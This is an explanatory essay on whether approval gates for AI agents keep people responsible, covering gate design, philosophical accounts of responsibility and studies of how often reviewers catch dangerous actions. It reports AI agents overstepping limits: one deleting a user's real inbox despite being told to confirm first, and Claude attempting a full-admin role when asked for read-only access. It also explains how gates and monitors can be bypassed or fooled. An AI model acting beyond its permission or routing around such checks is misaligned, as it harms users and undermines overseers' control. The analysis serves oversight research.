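# Human Approval of AI Actions: Does a Required Stop Preserve Responsibility?

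## What does it mean for an AI system to stop until a person approves?

Many AI systems halt before they take a consequential step and wait for a person to approve it. The arrangement matters most for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or paying bills, because an agent's mistake can do its damage before anyone has looked. Some companies add the stop by choice; in other settings the law insists on a human decision. People who favour the stop hope that a person will catch errors, and also that someone will remain responsible for whatever the system then does. The hope about responsibility is the harder one to check. (None of this concerns proposals to pause the development of AI: what halts here is one system, in the middle of a job.)

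A point at which an AI system cannot act until a person approves is usually called an approval gate. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents around language models, places approval gates in the "harness", the software that surrounds a model and constrains what it can do.

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent handles invoices. It reads an invoice, matches it to an order and prepares a payment of 48,000 euros to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. The change could be routine, or it could be the only visible sign of a theft, because fraudsters also write to companies in a supplier's name and give a new account number. A clerk in the accounts department must approve the payment before it goes out.

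### How the gate works

The agent cannot access the bank directly. To pay the supplier, it has to send another program a structured request, known as a tool call, with the payee, account number, amount and date. Software between the agent and the bank receives the call, finds a rule that covers such payments, and holds the call. The agent may carry on with other invoices, but the bank has not received the payment request.

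The software then sends the clerk a permission prompt, a message that describes the action and asks for a decision. Somebody chose which details of the payment to include. The prompt may show only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, or it may also show that the account number changed on Tuesday. If it omits the change, she will learn of it only by opening the supplier's file herself.

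The clerk can approve, refuse or amend the payment. She might amend it by restoring the old account number, or by holding the payment until someone has called the supplier on a number the company already had. If the prompt offers only yes and no, she has to refuse and start again to make a small correction. The software logs her decision, normally with her name and the time. A more thorough log also keeps a copy of the prompt, because without one nobody can tell later whether the screen showed the new account.

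Before this invoice arrived, someone also decided which actions would need a person's approval. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of need for human decision. Designers define the first kind beforehand, such as a type of action that always requires approval. The second arises exceptionally, when the system meets conditions it does not suit. Simple software can apply a rule like "every payment above 10,000 euros", but "anything unusual" requires something that can recognise the unusual. In an agent, that will often be a language model, possibly the same one that prepared the payment.

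Users can set some of these stops themselves through standing rules, which are permissions fixed in advance for a whole class of actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with members of the public. Each rule is set to "allow", "ask" or "never". "Ask" makes the agent stop for approval before every action in the class, "allow" lets it act without approval, and "never" forbids those actions.

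### What happens when nobody does anything

A company could supervise the same agent in other ways. The differences would be hard to notice while the clerk is at her desk and paying attention, so suppose she has gone home.

| Arrangement | When a person can step in | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Before the payment | The money stays where it is |
| Veto arrangement | Before the payment, until a deadline | The money leaves at the deadline |
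| Stop button | While the agent is working | The agent works through its list and pays |
| Review afterwards | After the payment | The money has gone and nobody has checked |

The distinction is much older than AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles remotely, with a computer doing part of the work. It set out ten levels of automation, which Tsamados and colleagues reprint. They range from level 1, where a person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out, to level 10, where the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

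The approval gate is level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which is a veto arrangement. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards. A stop button that interrupts work under way has no level of its own. The computer's work can be identical at levels 5 and 6, and the person may see the same information on the same screen. But if she doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. At a gate, someone has approved every payment that goes out. Under a veto arrangement, a payment may go out only because nobody objected, which could mean that the person agreed or that she never opened the message.

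A veto is also useful only if the person has enough time to use it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 version of the scale allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" rather than "plenty of time". Both two working days and two minutes at lunchtime fit that description, but only the first gives a person a real chance to object to a payment.

A company's label for its arrangement is a poor guide to whether it has a gate or a veto. A finance department worried about late payments might set its "approval step" to approve requests automatically after four hours, which would make it a veto arrangement. If requests lapse after four hours instead, the department still has a gate. The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" need the same care. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, reserves the first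 for a system that "cannot complete any task without human operation/confirmation", and the second for one that under normal conditions can manage without, or almost without, human intervention. By that standard the accounts agent is a mixture, because it may read and match a thousand invoices with no one watching and halt only when it is about to move money.

That mixture is hard to place on a single scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has one dimension, on which more automation means less human control. He treats the two as separate quantities and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The accounts agent is highly automated and the clerk has complete power over one step, but it is less obvious how much control this gives her overall. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automated work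 into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. The gate sits between choosing and executing. The clerk took no part in the first three stages, and unless she checks for herself, she judges the chosen action by what those stages produced.

Inaction can also cause harm. If the invoice is genuine, an unanswered request leaves a supplier unpaid. When a system blocks intruders from a network or closes a valve, waiting for approval may cause harm, so a designer might reasonably prefer to let the system act unless a person vetoes the action.

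### A gate in software and a gate in words

A user can also tell an agent to check with her before acting. As long as the agent complies, she will see no difference between this instruction and an enforced gate. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It worked well for weeks in a test inbox, but in February 2026 it deleted her real inbox, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Yue wrote in a post that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the post on his blog.

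Yan concludes from the incident that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The words "confirm before acting" reach the model as text, alongside the emails it is reading and the record of its own earlier steps. The model will usually follow them, but if it misreads them, or they drop out of the text it is working from, no later step checks whether anyone confirmed. With an enforced gate, the program with access to the bank will not send a payment without a recorded approval, so the 48,000 euros do not move even if the agent ignores its instructions completely.

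Yan built an enforcement point of this kind for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to a model that many agents use to reach outside services. Yan put a proxy, a program that relays requests, between the agent and the service. When the agent discovers a tool, the proxy has a language model label it by its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. When the agent calls the tool, the proxy looks up the user's rules for those labels and then forwards the call, blocks it, or holds it and prompts the user for approval. If several rules apply, the proxy follows the strictest. If no rule applies, or if the labelling fails or has low confidence, the proxy holds the call and prompts the user.

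This is an improvement on a polite request, but it can still fail. The labelling relies on the tool's name and description, which come from whoever runs the tool and may be misleading, and a confident but wrong label can let an action through. Yan tested the labelling on 100 unfamiliar tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The labels matched the human annotators' main label for 90 per cent of the tools and their exact set of action labels for 69 per cent.

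The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, since the labelling model does not inspect the details of a particular call. With the spending rule set to "ask", the proxy would therefore halt both the 48,000-euro payment and a 12-euro order of printer paper because both are payments, and the clerk could not tell from the label which one involves a new account number. A gate on the payment tool also does nothing if the agent can log in to the bank's website through a browser. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the system and can change its settings, has to close such routes, and an operator who can close them can usually also switch the gate off.

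### What "responsible" can mean

The levels on the engineering ladder leave out moral responsibility, a complaint that Tsamados and colleagues cite from another researcher, Kaber. They distinguish two purposes of human control. Performance control lets a person correct or replace a system that malfunctions. Socio-legal control covers decisions that call for social or legal judgement and, on a related view they report, for a morally accountable party, which the system itself cannot be. An approval gate might serve one purpose and fail at the other. A clerk who approves payments could catch many of the bad ones, yet it might be unfair to blame her for those she misses. Even if she catches none, her name is still on the form, and what that commits her to depends on which of several meanings of "responsible" people have in mind.

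Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an outcome. It normally requires control over what happened and knowledge of what one was doing. A clerk who notices the new account number on a payment, thinks it looks wrong and approves it anyway because she wants to leave has both. A clerk whose prompt shows only a name and an amount can refuse but may have no reason to. Most real cases will be less clear, partly because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion (automation bias) and look less closely as they handle more requests (approval fatigue).

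Accountability is a relationship between people, and someone can be in it without having done anything wrong. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, describes an actor who is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a manager, an auditor or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people mean when they praise an official as accountable. A gate can contribute to the mechanism because its log identifies an actor and preserves some of what she would have to explain, but it does not create a forum. If nobody with authority ever reads the log, the clerk's approval only makes her identifiable.

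Political scientists often treat answerability as the first stage of accountability. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press work on the subject uses the word for the duty to give reasons, which comes before any debate or sanction. In a wider sense, a person is answerable when she owes others an explanation for an outcome, whether or not she was at fault and even if they cannot punish her. For example, a supplier that has not been paid is owed an explanation of what happened, and "the agent prepared it" is not an adequate one.

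Liability means being legally required to compensate for a harm or being subject to punishment for it. The law can impose liability without blame. For instance, product liability rules can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that the manufacturer was careless.

Blame, the duty to explain and liability do not always go together. Suppose the new account belongs to a fraudster, and the clerk followed her training by ringing the supplier on the number in the file, which the fraudster had also got changed. The clerk had good reason to believe the payment was sound, so blaming her would be unfair, but she still owes her colleagues and the supplier an explanation. The finance director, who never saw the payment, has to justify the company's procedures to the board and may lose a bonus. The company bears the loss and ordinarily still owes the supplier for the goods.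 Now suppose the clerk approved the payment without reading anything and the account was genuine. She was careless and deserves criticism, but she caused no harm for which she could be liable, and because the supplier was paid, probably no one will ever ask her about it.

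## Why would a required stop keep responsibility with people?

If the agent had paid 48,000 euros to a thief without anyone's approval, the company might struggle to find a person who deserved the blame. The clerk would have done nothing, and the people who built the agent could say they had no way to foresee this payment. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. People who favour a required stop hope, among other things, that it will close the gap.

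### The gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the usual conditions of responsibility, which are control and knowledge. Ordinary machines raise few problems because the manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and by starting it the operator "signals her acceptance" of responsibility for the results. In his example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

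A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. Nobody told the lift to do that. The manufacturer could not have predicted it either, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Proving that the lifts do well on average doesn't help, since a particular passenger could still be left waiting.

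An accounts agent built on a language model usually doesn't keep learning while it works, so part of this argument doesn't carry over. But Matthias also pointed out that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people have to infer its behaviour from tests. That is still largely true. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could fairly be blamed for a war crime that such a weapon committed.

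Matthias considered something like an approval gate in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He calls it the "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, and rejects it because hospitals would use the program precisely where they had no expert. He adds that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. That last claim goes too far, because the accounts agent saves the company a great deal of work even if a clerk looks at every payment. At the end of the paper, he raises the more serious worry that supervision fails when the machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast for her.

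### Somebody did it

At an approval gate, no money moves until a person acts, so somebody has sent every payment that goes out. People are normally responsible for what they do on purpose. This argument from authorship is simple, and it explains why a gate might matter more than a veto arrangement.

Two of Matthias's examples show how far a required stop could keep responsibility with people. In one, a rover on Mars steers itself into a hole, and Matthias thinks the operator is obviously not responsible, because the rover's software took it there rather than a manual command. A required stop would restore the manual command. In the other, a NASA technician steers the rover remotely through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in the same way. Matthias still doesn't think the technician is responsible, even though a person gave the command, because the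 technician had too little control over the result.

So the authorship argument needs another premise, about what the person did on purpose. The clerk meant to pay a supplier. She is the author of a payment, but whether she is responsible for paying a thief depends on what she knew or should have found out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, also deny that being "in the loop" is enough for control, quoting two other researchers' description of a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

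### A chance to know and to refuse

A better argument for the gate is that it gives the clerk a chance to have both control and knowledge. By the time the prompt reaches her, the agent has settled on one action, which she can examine and reject. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift could not foresee which trip would go wrong, but the clerk can see the proposed payment before it is made, with the new account number if the prompt is a good one. This is probably the best reply to Matthias, because his responsibility gap comes from the machine's unpredictability, and the clerk doesn't have to predict an action that is already on her screen.

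The reply works better for some actions than for others. Most people can understand a payment from its description, but someone may read every character of a forty-line command that reorganises a company's files and still have little idea which files will be missing afterwards.

Sometimes the decisive fact isn't on the screen. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on software that monitors an AI system by reading its record. If two runs leave exactly the same record but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, the monitor has to give both the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record won't help. A clerk who reads only the prompt has the same problem. If a genuine change of bank and a fraudulent one produce identical screens, she can't tell them apart however carefully she reads, and she will have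 to ring somebody. Li and colleagues want a final human sign-off where the rules require an answerable person, but they say naming someone isn't enough, because the signer needs evidence, time and the power to act.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a more exact test of whether people's control is good enough to make them responsible. They took "meaningful human control", which began as a slogan in debates about autonomous weapons, and gave it two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They build on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is her own. For an automated system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and the machine together as the mechanism.

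Tracking means that the whole arrangement responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. To spell this out, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For the 48,000 euros, the test comes to this:

- If the account belonged to the supplier, the payment would go out.
- If the account belonged to a thief, the payment would not go out.

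A clerk who approves whatever appears fails the second line, since she would have approved the thief's account too. The arrangement as a whole could still pass if the agent checks every new account against a reliable register, but then her click contributes nothing. The clerk's reason for refusing a payment also matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but in fact relied on snow in the background of the photographs. Similarly, a clerk who refuses payments only because they exceed 40,000 euros would stop this theft but approve a later one of 39,000 euros.

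Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame or praise her for those effects. Clicking to approve an action does not, by itself, give her either kind of understanding. A prompt with her name on it might help her see that she can be held responsible, but she won't learn from it that the agent sometimes misreads invoices.

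Responsibility can also rest on what someone understood earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility to his earlier decision to drink. If the clerk approves requests without checking them because the finance director gave her 600 a day, knowing what would happen, we may trace responsibility to the director rather than to her.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case that is especially difficult for anyone who relies on a required stop. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for using it, so there is a responsibility gap. The same thing could easily happen in an accounts department. The developer knows that the agent ignores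 changes of bank details and thinks the clerk will look out for them, while the clerk knows that her name is on the payment but thinks the software has checked the account. The required stop has helped to create this gap, because it allowed the developer to stop worrying about the problem.

The two conditions don't require a gate, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that somebody must decide close to the time of each action. They accept that a person can control a system from a distance if the system, the training and the institutions around it are good enough.

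### Agreeing to be responsible

People can take on some responsibilities just by agreeing to them. A guarantor who signs for a friend's rent owes it if the friend doesn't pay, even though she has never lived in the flat. Approving an AI agent's action may work the same way, making the clerk who approves it responsible for it.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens defend a bold version of this idea. They argue that a person of sufficiently high standing, such as a military commander, could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if this agreement were her only connection to the weapon's actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility and see it as a burden that comes with a prestigious office.

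But blame depends on what a person did and what she knew at the time, so it can't be transferred like a debt. If I sign a paper accepting the blame for a colleague's lie, I still haven't lied. Punishing a commander for a killing she could neither foresee nor prevent would be just as unfair if she had signed such a paper. She might deserve blame for signing so rashly, but not for the killing.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, Maximilian Kiener (2022) rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal but thinks that people can take on answerability for a harm before or after it happens. He compares this with consent, where someone changes what others may do simply by saying so. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains what an answerable person owes. Certain people, such as those the action harmed, can demand her reasons. She can justify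 the action by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse herself by conceding the fault and showing why it would be unfair to blame her. Others may blame her only if she can do neither. On this view, a clerk whose prompt showed only a name and an amount can be answerable for paying the thief and still have a good excuse.

A signature can make even a powerless person answerable, but it is less clear that a click on a prompt counts as a signature. If accepting answerability is like giving consent, it should presumably fail when consent would, such as when the person didn't know what she was agreeing to or had no real option to refuse. A clerk whose job consists of pressing "approve" may never have agreed to anything beyond her hours and wages. The argument from acceptance fits the finance director, who chose to use an unpredictable agent, better than the clerk, who was simply given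 it to work with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, summarising Fischer and Ravizza, write that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the outcome.

### Someone who has to answer will check

The other arguments concern who is responsible once a payment has gone wrong. The incentive argument is that fewer payments will go wrong, because someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to check it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly insist that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, and is not just a way to find a culprit.

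An approver's motive to check can be weaker than it sounds. In an invented example, one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a ten-minute phone call exposes four frauds in five. When a fraud gets through, the company traces it to the approver half the time, and she loses a bonus of 10,000 euros. The call saves her an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 4 euros. If she values ten minutes of her working day at 5 euros, she won't make the call. The company would want her to, because on a 48,000-euro payment the call saves it an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 48,000 = 38.40 euros.

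A more selective gate would make the call worth more to the clerk. If the gate stops only payments to changed accounts, and one in 50 of those is fraudulent, the call is worth 80 euros to her. So the incentive argument supports asking her about a few risky payments much more than it supports asking her about every payment.

Her decisions also depend on what she has to answer for. If her manager asks about bad approvals but never about bad refusals, her safest course is to refuse anything slightly odd and let the suppliers wait. She also may not feel answerable at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite several authors who argue that people who depend on computers for their decisions can come to feel less responsible for them. Experiments that count how many bad actions people catch are a better guide here than reasoning about motives.

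### A name in the log

The argument from the record is the most modest of the five. It doesn't require that the clerk had much control or checked anything. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible when something goes wrong. People trying to find out what happened can at least use the log to see whom to ask first.

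That is useful as long as they don't stop there. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies how such arrangements fail, concludes that the causes are often outside the human's control and warns lawmakers against "scapegoating". The clerk's name is easy to find, but the decision to leave the account number off her screen may be in the minutes of a meeting two years ago. Someone in her position can become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. A fuller record would also name whoever designed the prompt and whoever set the rule that triggered it.

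### Suppose there is no gap

Some philosophers think the problem doesn't exist. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with the new machines.

This view has some support in ordinary life, where people answer for dogs, children and employees whose behaviour they can't predict in detail, usually because of an earlier choice or a role they occupy. Even Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning about its dangers, though he sets this aside as "a different point". For someone who denies the gap, it is close to the main point. The finance director gave an agent access to the bank, knowing that it would sometimes pay the wrong people, and can answer for that decision whether or not a clerk approved each payment.

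Matthias could reply that answering for the decision to use an agent is not the same as answering for this payment to this thief. Much of the dispute is about how closely responsibility has to fit the particular outcome. If a general decision to take the risk is enough, the company doesn't need a gate to keep someone responsible, and the main remaining reason to have one is that it might stop some thefts. If it isn't enough, a gate helps by attaching a human decision to each payment, but a click alone is not sufficient because it doesn't let the clerk know about the theft.

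A gap may also be tolerable in some cases. In Matthias's story of the hand-steered rover, nobody is responsible for the loss and society bears the cost, as it often does through taxes or insurance. A company can insure itself against fraudulent invoices, but insurance would be a poor answer to someone a machine wrongly accused of a crime.

### What is the person there to do?

Responsibility is only one reason to put a person in the way of a machine. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers who require a human rarely say what they want the human to do. The three American law professors list nine roles that a policymaker might have in mind. A clerk who approves everything unread would fill several of them quite well:

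| Role | What the person is for | Would the unread click do? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching errors and bias, and fitting decisions to circumstances | No |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down | Only if she notices the breakdown |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons that make a decision legitimate | No, she has none to give |
| Dignitary | Protecting the dignity of the people affected | Doubtful |
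| Accountability | Giving others someone to hold liable or censure | Yes, though perhaps unfairly |
| Stand-in | Showing that someone has done something, or standing in for other people and human values | Only for show |
| Friction | Slowing decisions down | Yes, slightly |
| Warm body | Preserving a human job | Yes |
| Interface | Linking the system to its users | Possibly |

Crootof and colleagues point out that one person often fills several roles at once, not all of them meant to make the system more accurate. Error correction and accountability tend to fall to the same person, because a supervisor is the last one who can affect the outcome. That may be why people readily assume that someone who is there to take responsibility will also catch mistakes. The roles can also conflict. A clerk who takes two days over each payment adds friction but may leave good suppliers unpaid. If the company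 only wants a delay, a timer would cost less than a clerk.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for fraudulent benefit claims. It sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't monitor and, if it received no reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud. That gives a wrongly accused claimant an official to question, but if reviewers do no better than before, more than two in five of the accusations they approve will still be false.

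## Do people catch the actions they should refuse?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer sometimes refuses. A clerk who approves every payment, including fraudulent ones, only delays each theft by a few seconds and puts her name on it. Critics call this a rubber stamp. To test their objection, researchers need to know the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of actions she should refuse that she does refuse. They can rarely measure this from ordinary work, because nobody counts the bad actions that go unnoticed. They have to plant bad actions or find a case where they can work out afterwards which actions the reviewer should have refused.

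### One dangerous command

Programming agents often ask for permission before they run a command on someone's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, reports a controlled study of how people respond to such requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

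Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", the automated check it planned to use in place of most of the prompts. In auto mode, a classifier model either blocks or allows each action the agent proposes. It is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent.

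Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check let through. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the software check missed, about 5 per cent. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16, so whatever made a command hard for the check seems to have made it hard for people too. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. This gives little support to the common argument that human review is needed because a person will notice what software misses. A person might do better if she reviewed only the few commands for which the check's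 result was uncertain, but the study didn't test that.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans would run in auto mode by default from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the company's, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also points out that the check would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

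The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the command deleted everything. A programmer with three weeks of unsaved work might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A real mistake could be much harder to spot. The study also covered only one kind of work, so it doesn't show that an accounts clerk would catch the same share of fraudulent invoices.

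Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped, but not how many harmless ones. A check that blocked everything would catch 100 per cent of dangerous commands and still be useless. At one customer, Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the check is useful without getting in the way. That would be more convincing if we knew how many of those blocks were correct.

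Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The customers had agreed to such use of their data, and a model graded the harm in each session. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison agrees with the experiment and avoids its artificial setting, but it is a much weaker test because the two groups of users may have differed in their work or their caution, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

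### What an approval rate leaves out

People approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic infers that many of them are clicking by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it because most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as the company acknowledges.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous. These four imaginary reviewers all have high approval rates:

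| Reviewer | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 995 | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 5 of 5 | 0 of 995 | 99.5% |
| Fussy about the wrong things | 0 of 5 | 30 of 995 | 97% |
| Fussy but catches every danger | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% |

The perfect reviewer approves more than Claude Code's users do. The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches every dangerous action and the other catches none. Nobody can calculate the catch rate from the approval rate without knowing how many actions were dangerous and which ones people refused. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are reading the requests has to plant some bad ones, as Anthropic did.

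Catch rates matter because an agent that takes thousands of actions gives its reviewer many chances to miss a dangerous one. If each of the same 5 dangerous actions has an equal and independent chance of being caught, the chance of catching all five is the catch rate raised to the fifth power. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, that is about 0.005 per cent, so at least one dangerous action is almost certain to get through. At 89 per cent, it is about 56 per cent, which leaves a 44 per cent chance that at least one gets through. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the reviewer would need a catch rate of about 99 per cent.

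The assumption of independence is probably false, because whether a reviewer catches any of the five may depend on whether they understand what the commands do. In the extreme case, a reviewer catches either all five or none. The chance that at least one gets through is then lower than under independence, but it is still 86.4 per cent for the testers, compared with 11 per cent for the check.

### Why people say yes

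One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on several years of experiments, describes how she measured this bias in 80 students on a simulated flying task. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed buttons in response to certain events. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

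The aid gave no alert for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call it an omission error when people fail to notice a problem that the machine hasn't flagged. On six other occasions the aid made a wrong recommendation. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six recommendations, even though the correct information was on the same screen, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Following a wrong recommendation is called a commission error.

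Approving a bad action at a gate is closest to a commission error. But a clerk can also make an omission error if the agent leaves out the new account number and she doesn't look for it.

Relying on the aid was still reasonable, because the students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. Automation bias may be so hard to get rid of because accepting the machine's suggestion usually works. But a reviewer's job is to catch the cases where it doesn't, so a habit that improves her overall accuracy can make her useless at that job.

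Skitka then tried some remedies on another 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's recommendations, telling students that they must verify every recommendation, and giving them a partner each made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but omission errors stayed about the same. So a line on the permission prompt asking the clerk to "review carefully" probably won't prevent many errors.

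The students were beginners, but experienced professionals have trouble too. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots in a setup very similar to an approval gate. The automation proposed an action, and the pilot could disallow it. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation was going to carry out the instruction inappropriately.

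The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when short of time, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at noticing when the automation was carrying out an instruction inappropriately, most of all when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame a combination of poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

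That second cause weakens the reply to Matthias that an approver doesn't have to predict an action she can see. The pilots could see the proposal but still had to work out what would happen if they consented.

AI agents can also do more than anyone asked. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check stopped it. A hurried reviewer expecting a request for billing access might have mistaken this for one and approved it.

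Approval fatigue is a separate problem because it builds up as people answer more requests. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Tiredness only partly explains the drop. Someone who has approved 80 harmless commands has fairly good evidence that the next one will be harmless too. Reading it carefully takes time and will almost certainly turn up nothing. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, the reviewer has even less reason to read each prompt, so she may be more likely to miss the mistakes that remain.

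Some of the drop from 17 to 5 per cent may have a cause other than fatigue. People who click quickly get through more prompts in the same time, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Regular breaks might bring tired reviewers back to 17 per cent, but they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

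*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that automation bias erodes people's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. This matters for blame as well as safety, because when 910 out of 1,053 people make the same mistake, it is hard to argue that any one of them was unusually careless.

### Does it help to be answerable?

If the incentive argument is right, an approval gate could improve the approver's judgement just by recording her name, but the evidence for this is mixed.

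After her first experiment, Skitka asked the students whether the automated aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors of both kinds. Perhaps they had stopped checking because they felt the aid was responsible. But they answered the question afterwards, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

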